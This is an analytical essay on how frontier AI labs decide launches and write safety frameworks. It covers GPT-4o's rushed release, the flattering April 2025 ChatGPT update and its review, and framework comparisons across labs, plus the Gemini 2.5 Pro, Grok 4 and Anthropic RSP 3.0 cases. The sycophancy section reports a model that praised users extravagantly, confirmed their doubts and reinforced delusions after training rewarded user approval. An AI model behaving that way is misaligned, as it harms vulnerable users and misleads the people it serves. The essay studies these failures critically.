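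OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three of the four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. Kahn and colleagues report that after the launch, a safety researcher told coworkers the persuasion risk might be high. OpenAI had said it would not release a model with a high rating. The company attributes the higher scores in later tests to a flaw in those tests. Outsiders can't tell who was right, but a few more weeks of testing might have settled the question before the release.

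### Google's conference as a test of the race explanation

According to race models, a lab tests less when a rival is about to get ahead. Google's annual developer conference opened on 14 May 2024, one day after the GPT-4o launch. Kahn and colleagues' sources said OpenAI chose 13 May to draw attention away from Google and prevent talk of Google pulling ahead. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. But if it had picked a working day in May for reasons unrelated to Google, the chance of that day falling just before the conference would have been about 1 in 20, so a coincidence is possible but unlikely.

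Competition explains the launch date better than it explains the short test. OpenAI knew about the conference beforehand and could have started testing sooner, unless the model was not ready. It could also have demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May and released it later, as it did with the new voice features, which it held back until the autumn for more safety tests. A demonstration alone might have drawn most of the press coverage away from Google, so OpenAI's leaders must have seen either some further advantage in releasing the rest of the model at once or very little danger in doing so.

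A lab acting rationally would compare what it would lose by waiting with the harm that waiting might prevent. Suppose that a two-week delay would lose OpenAI publicity worth 10 units, and that a serious fault would do it 200 units of harm. Waiting is worthwhile only if the extra tests have more than a 5% chance of catching such a fault. OpenAI's leaders may have thought the chance was far lower, since GPT-4o succeeded models that millions of people already used. But they committed to the date before they had the test results, so they were relying on confidence they already had.

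The Decoder suggests that management may have thought fears about current AI were exaggerated. This would be a different problem from competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists a race for market share and overconfident founders as separate distortions in the frontier AI industry. A rule that also delayed Google would ease the pressure to hurry, but it would not change the mind of a chief executive who is sure the tests will find nothing.

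Families suing OpenAI have since made stronger claims about the race. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died in July 2025, alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and cut months of testing to a week. Her lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), includes the remark about the launch party that the Post had already published, so it is not fully independent of the press reports. No court has ruled on these claims. Documents showing an earlier schedule with a later launch date would support the claim about the deadline and show how much testing time OpenAI gave up to compete with Google.

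OpenAI reportedly hurried again in September 2024, when it released o1, which was better at reasoning and mathematics. Kahn and colleagues' source said Altman wanted it out almost as soon as training finished, largely to impress investors in a funding round of up to $7 billion. Many of Murati's teams thought o1 was not ready, but Altman went ahead. The team that refines a model's responses normally finishes before launch, but it was still working on o1 weeks afterwards. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the release and said OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously.

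If the source is right, OpenAI rushed its tests because of investors as well as a rival's event. Both motives fit a company that fears falling behind. The rush also fits a simpler routine, in which the chief executive sets the date and the testers get whatever time is left. If testers still had only nine days before a launch with no funding round or rival event nearby, the routine would be the better explanation.

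### How the flattering update passed its review

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how the company came to release an update it regretted. Sycophancy here means trying to please the user, which includes flattery but also confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, software scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in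 ChatGPT. Because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, this signal probably rewarded flattery. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they also weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI tested the update. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They gave these to some users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH, and four employees said that users were also more likely to come back to it every day.

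The table combines the two accounts of the review.

| Check | What staff looked at | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, using fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring versions |
| A/B tests | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it and returned more often |
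| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt in conversation | Slightly off |

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had seemed off to the team because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy informally and nobody recorded it in the review. The channel's dates and membership would show whether managers had a specific warning or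 only a report of vague unease.

OpenAI also had no launch test that could have quantified the unease. It had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made their work part of the launch review. The tests that could block a launch focused on people trying to misuse the model, and a model can flatter users who aren't misusing it. Yet the danger was already known. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

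OpenAI writes that "we decided to launch the model" because users who had tried it responded well. It does not say who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but that does not establish who had the final say.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours.

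### Why good scores outweighed the testers

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", when its evaluations and A/B tests had gone well. The review process made the decision to launch fairly predictable. Managers had several favourable numbers, one unfavourable opinion and no rule for how much unease was enough to stop a launch, so a manager who wanted to wait would have had only that opinion to justify the delay.

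The A/B test results were also less independent than they looked, because engineers had used people's approval both to train the model and to check it. A version that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing. The A/B tests therefore added little protection, just as parallel teams add little when they rely on the same test set.

Choosing the highest-rated of several versions makes the problem worse. Suppose that users' ratings depend equally on how useful a version is and how much it flatters, and that the two vary independently. If OpenAI tries five versions and picks the one with the highest rating, it will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations more useful and more flattering than a typical version, but the managers will see only the higher rating. Trying more versions increases both the
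 expected usefulness and the expected flattery of the version chosen.

Average ratings can also hide rare but serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people, too few to affect an average noticeably. Some of them might even improve the trial's results, because someone who has become dependent on a chatbot comes back every day and raises the return rate as a satisfied user would. OpenAI had some reason to suspect that heavy use could accompany harm. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though their difficulties may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

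The testers noticed what the metrics didn't show because they spent a lot of time talking to the model and knew how it was supposed to behave. How far OpenAI should have deferred to them depends on how often they also felt uneasy about good updates. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 90% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Their unease then raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 25%. That may not justify cancelling an update, but it probably justifies another week of testing, and OpenAI had no urgent reason to release HH in April. Nobody has published how often the testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. With that record, we could tell whether the managers were ignoring a reliable warning or had reasonably learned to discount one that was often wrong.

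### The case that OpenAI accepted the risk

A sceptic would say that the review did what OpenAI wanted. On this view, the company needed more people to use and pay for ChatGPT, flattery brought users back, and managers accepted some danger to a minority. Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, makes this argument in a lawsuit (Tech Justice Law Project, *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2025). He alleges that OpenAI and Altman designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic, knowing that it would cause depression and psychosis in some users.

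Hill and Valentino-DeVries lend some support to this reading. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. In its account of the update, OpenAI says that users liked HH and lists patterns of use among the things that A/B tests measure, but it does not mention that HH brought people back more often. OpenAI staff had also discussed the underlying danger in 2020, when they argued over Replika, an app for creating AI companions that ran on OpenAI's technology. Some users had come to depend on it. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

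OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. The quick withdrawal of HH is consistent both with an honest mistake and with a company that expected flattery to be popular and then found it embarrassing. However, HH annoyed many of OpenAI's most vocal users within a day or two, so even a company that cared only about engagement should have wanted a test for excessive flattery. A review that missed the problem therefore explains the release better than a deliberate gamble does.

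OpenAI's next decision looks more like a calculated trade-off. It replaced HH with a version from late March, known as GG. Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it anyway because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. A blind spot in the tests can't explain this decision, because Altman had already described the fault publicly.

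Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show what kind of harm was at stake when OpenAI decided which version to restore, but the count does not separate GG from other versions or show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training methods and more safeguards for honesty. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the statement "relatively thin" but praised OpenAI's longer follow-up, comparing it to the reports engineers write after a service breaks down.

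In the longer account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches on testers' judgement even when the A/B results looked good, the opposite of what it had done with HH. It began adding tests for sycophancy to the launch review, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations. Cyert and March would have expected a narrower response, aimed almost entirely at flattery.

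GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less flattering and challenged delusional ideas more often. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns over long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

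The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality. The same month Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, telling them that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

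A less flattering model is only indirect evidence of a better launch review, because engineers may have fixed flattery in training while managers kept trusting the same numbers. The clearest sign that the change in launch review had lasted would be OpenAI delaying an update because its testers objected, even though the update did well in A/B tests. OpenAI could show this by publishing the testers' objections to each update since May 2025 and how managers responded.

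Courts may see such records first. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge as 8 states allege ChatGPT harms* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's agreeable design can reinforce dangerous beliefs. The states have not proved their claims. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving its safeguards.

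## Why labs publish similar safety frameworks, and how far they keep to them

OpenAI rated the risks of GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework. By the end of 2025, eleven other companies had published safety frameworks with much the same parts and sometimes the same phrases. All twelve first appeared before any law required them, so they are a good test of whether labs copy one another or reach the same conclusions independently. Outsiders can also compare the promises in the frameworks with what the labs later did.

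### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed the idea behind these frameworks in 2023. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes its core as a promise made in advance to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a dangerous capability.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
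| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | The deadline for the Seoul promise falls, at a summit in Paris |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve frameworks, including a draft from xAI |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force from January 2026 |
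| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; METR again counts twelve frameworks |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a second framework, to meet Californian and European rules |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that already had detailed policies when they signed the Seoul commitments. Nine more companies published policies between the summit and March 2025, bringing METR's list to twelve. Four companies signed the commitments later, for a total of 20 signatories. According to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM and Samsung published something narrower, and six signatories published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

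The total had probably changed little by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework, and neither had Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which never signed in Seoul. A public count can miss some frameworks because companies that sign the EU code give theirs to the EU's AI Office.

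Since then, the growth has come from new versions and additional documents. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. It also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025.

### What the documents share

For the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked each of the twelve policies for nine elements and found 89 of the 108 possible matches. The policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine elements, while Cohere's had the fewest, with four.

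All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a way to update the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. The parts that would constrain a lab most were among the least common. Only eight companies said when they would halt development, and only seven said they would test hard enough to bring out a model's full capabilities.

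Most of the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and about half cover AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind also includes manipulation of people and misaligned models, while Meta covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Cohere covers discrimination, insecure code and sexual exploitation of children, but leaves out self-replicating AI and nuclear weapons because it considers the research on their likelihood too immature. xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most of the others describe dangerous capabilities in words.

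Some of the frameworks use similar wording. OpenAI's highest biological tier covers a model that lets an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft's covers a model that helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat". Google DeepMind uses the term "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon uses "Critical Capability Thresholds". Any careful team might separate help for novices from help for experts, because the danger differs. Two teams are less likely to choose the same adjectives by chance.

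### Law, imitation and shared advisers

Of the three sources of isomorphism that DiMaggio and Powell described, legal pressure is the easiest to test by comparing dates. It cannot have started the frameworks, since METR's list reached twelve companies four months before the EU code and six months before SB 53. But governments had asked for frameworks in Seoul, and the nine later companies published theirs around the agreed date. The first drafts of the EU code were also circulating by then, and Pistillo quotes one that already required a "Safety and Security Framework", so companies could anticipate the requirement. Government pressure without penalties did not persuade every company, as eight of the 20 signatories missed the deadline and still had no full framework at the end of the year.

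At first, the labs mostly influenced the lawmakers. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of AI rules and cases). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as much narrower than one the governor vetoed in 2024. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five had published a framework before the law existed.

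Since then the law has begun to shape the documents, most visibly at OpenAI. The 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists the same four for the EU code. OpenAI concedes that its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory" and that tests before release may not be the best way to deal with it. The company seems to have added the category because European rules name it, before it had a method for handling it.

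OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework alongside a new framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says that the new framework applies relevant parts of it to legal requirements. So far there is no evidence that the two documents lead to different decisions. Such evidence would be needed to show the decoupling that an institutional theorist would suspect, with one document for regulators and another for staff.

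DiMaggio and Powell expected uncertainty to encourage imitation, and that uncertainty is present here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain and notes that outside checks on compliance are scarce. Companies therefore adopted the design before anyone could show that it reduces risk. The shared phrases also suggest imitation, though Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and investor, so its staff may have got the wording directly from OpenAI's staff.

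The evidence is clearest for the influence of shared advisers. The nonprofit METR supplied the original idea, publishes template frameworks and offers to help labs that are considering one. Another nonprofit, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, publishes guidance on implementing frameworks. OpenAI writes that its governance framework draws on METR's proposal, industry best practice and new laws, so it acknowledges all three routes. But companies like to credit respectable sources, so this acknowledgement is weaker evidence than the templates and drafting help. Internal drafts would show which sentences came from advisers, rivals' documents or lawyers.

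### Similar companies with similar interests

A rational-actor explanation can account for the similarity without assuming that labs copy each other. Companies that build similar models face similar dangers, sell to similar customers and answer to the same regulators, so they might well arrive at similar rules independently.

Labs' frameworks match their models' capabilities only loosely, which is evidence against shared dangers as the reason the frameworks are similar. Magic builds coding models, yet its policy has a threshold for biological weapons. In early 2025 DeepSeek had a model that it said beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks, but it has published no framework. This could be because DeepSeek answers to different regulators. Zhang and colleagues recount that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed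 industry alliance. The companies promised to carry out safety assessments before release, which Chinese rules already require.

Mistral is harder to explain, because it is European, it signed the Seoul commitments, and the EU regulates it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that its leaders consistently play down frontier risk. A rational company that thinks a danger is small has little reason to write rules for it, so the rational-actor explanation can account for Mistral, but only by assuming that similar companies can hold very different beliefs. Belonging to a particular circle of companies, advisers and summits predicts whether a company has a framework at least as well as the power of its models does, although it did not lead Mistral to adopt one.

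Shared interests better explain what the frameworks leave out. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies resist precise triggers because vagueness preserves their flexibility with regulators and competitors. A trigger set too low brings false alarms and pressure to relax it, and a precise one exposes trade-offs that managers would rather not disclose. Since every lab has these reasons, they could all end up with vague triggers without copying one another.

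SB 53 may also give companies some reason to write promises that nobody can prove they broke, since they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. The fines are a weak reason to keep an expensive promise, because the law applies to large developers with revenues above $500 million, and one fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for them.

The labs' positions on AI legislation also look calculated, since a lab has to change little to comply with a law that requires what it already does, and the law binds its rivals too. According to the United States Studies Centre, Anthropic backed SB 53 early, while OpenAI and Meta gave it soft support and warned against a patchwork of state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that OpenAI proposed turning the state laws into a federal one in June 2026.

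Recent changes to the frameworks have also gone in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic (in its February 2026 rewrite), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on competitors. Race models predict this specific content, because a lab that stops alone loses ground, though imitation could also produce the shared pattern. The labs' shared interests therefore probably explain the loopholes, while advisers and imitation explain why the documents have the same structure and vocabulary.

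### What the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve documents for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment, and governance. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (not mentioned in the document) to 100% (meets the highest possible standard). Two researchers scored the documents first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

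The table shows their results beside two other assessments. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts graded each company's framework in July 2026. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined an older set of promises. A dash means the assessment did not cover the company.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
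|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 67% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | – | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | D | – |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | 43% |

The framework scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues set a high standard, with criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed deadly risks for decades. Comparing labs with each other is more useful. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where that company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the governance gap, because labs can borrow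 audits and risk officers from other industries. If labs imitated each other strongly, they should have adopted these provisions too. They appear to have copied the general structure of other frameworks without the provisions that would give someone else power over a decision.

No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it is willing to accept, and almost none described a way to find unknown dangers. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework that came third. Because the criteria assess only the text of the frameworks, a careful lab can score below a careless one that has a more detailed document. The scores also don't show whether a lab has set a threshold too high to matter.

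### Whether companies kept earlier promises

The White House commitments are a better guide to conduct because companies had months or years to act on them before the study. Fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple followed in 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has external testers attack its model or runs a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, two researchers separately searched for evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

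On average, the companies met 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25, and Apple the fewest, with four. All 16 reported what their models can do, which is also useful for marketing. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority, and only Anthropic showed that it had an insider-threat programme.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its details support the lower figure. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points on the three indicators, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, and the remaining two can have had only one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

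A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and labs have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some of the high scores are also weak evidence of compliance. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but half of them make no audio or image models to watermark.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Shared professional norms could explain this gap, and the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members are also among the richest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most to lose from new regulation. Comparing Amazon's and Meta's scores from before and after they joined in May 2024 would help separate the forum's influence from existing differences between members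 and other companies.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a report three weeks late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and presented it as its most advanced model. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released it without the documentation it had promised to the American government and at international summits. A year earlier, the company had pledged to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses, as quoted in the newsletter Transformer.

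On 16 April, Google followed with a six-page model card, a short document on a model's abilities and safety tests. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its safety information "meager". A Google spokesperson said that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate" and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. In August, Fortune (2025) reported a letter in which British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and objected that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind answered that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments, including those made in Seoul.

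Google's defence rests on the timetable in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which promises one detailed technical report for each family of models after the family becomes generally available. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview, so the report was not late by that timetable. But people could misuse a preview as easily as a finished product, so the timetable's definition of release did not serve the purpose of the promise. In that sense the delay was decoupling, though it did not require Google to ignore any internal rule.

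If Google's staff had already finished the safety tests, they could have written six pages on the results before the launch without delaying it. Waiting to publish makes sense as a calculated choice only if the tests were incomplete or Google preferred to launch without a public discussion of the results. The dates on the internal test reports would show which was the case, but Google has not published them.

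Later model cards came on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the one for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day the model launched. Competition had not eased by then, so competitive pressure alone does not explain the earlier delay. The best explanation is that Google's routine was to publish these documents when a model became generally available, and that it changed this routine after people complained. A company protecting its reputation might have made the same change, but it would have had reason to act before the complaints because its promises were already public.

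### Grok 4: a launch without a report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. That framework was still a draft, five months after the Seoul deadline. The draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. In August xAI published the final version without those thresholds. It also published a model card for Grok 4 that month.

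A missed deadline explains the late model card reasonably well, because a young company still writing its policy might not have had the paperwork ready. It does not explain the missing thresholds. If xAI had kept them, it would have had to add safeguards or explain why it had not. Deleting the thresholds removed the conflict without any change to the model, which looks more like a deliberate way to avoid that work than an oversight. A more innocent explanation is that staff had already judged the draft thresholds to be poor measures of danger. An edit history would help to decide between these two explanations. If someone proposed the deletion before the cyber results came in, a deliberate attempt to avoid the work becomes much less likely.

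At launch, xAI's conduct fell short of its written policy, an example of the older kind of decoupling, between policy and practice. In August, xAI narrowed the gap by lowering the policy's requirements.

xAI's own account is more favourable. In a survey behind Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), it reported that it had put most of the framework's policies and safeguards fully into operation. Anthropic gave the same answer, while OpenAI's implementation was still in progress. xAI's answer may be true of the August version, which contains less to implement. By July 2026 the institute's reviewers could find no procedure at xAI that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The company could therefore follow its framework to the letter and still release a model that had crossed one.

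## Anthropic in early 2026: one commitment dropped, another kept

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an unconditional pledge to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. That pledge was more important than the thresholds xAI had deleted from its own framework six months earlier. Two days later, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, although the government was threatening to blacklist the company. The same leaders made both choices, so an explanation that fits only one choice is probably incomplete.

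### What version 3.0 changed

In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says the 2024 edition maintained a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That commitment applied whatever other labs did. Version 3.0 replaces it with one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the recommendations in the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

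Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own plans for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious insider could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models' alignment, but it guarantees no particular level of safety.

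Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, depending on its competitors. The first two situations involve "highly capable" models, which it defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Evidence required | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
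| Competitors are careful | Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of that kind | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead. The second requires all relevant competitors to be careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. If several labs are level and one of them has weak safeguards, Anthropic has not promised to delay. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the size of the leading team's lead limits how careful that team can be.

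In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is real progress, although Anthropic set the goal itself and made its own assessment of whether it had been met.

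Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all of Anthropic's public models and its riskiest internal ones. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It may argue from marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to that already posed by rivals' models. Suppose an Anthropic model would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe on its own, but rivals' models already pose a 10% risk through mostly the same dangers, so releasing Anthropic's model raises the total to 10.5%. The relevant figure under the old policy was the 5%, but in a marginal-risk argument it is the added half a percentage point. Anthropic must still disclose the absolute risk if it is high, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

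### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one lab stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky adds that the old pledge had never bound the company as tightly as some people believed. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast".

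*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin is more critical. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin complains that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its policy with a weaker compliance framework, which has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

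The honesty argument is a good one, but a promise can be useful even if the company might break it. Under the old policy, an employee who wanted a delay could cite a public rule, and a chief executive who overruled her would have had to break the rule or visibly change it. Under the new policy, she first has to show that Anthropic has a significant lead or that every relevant competitor is careful, and she may not have the information to show either.

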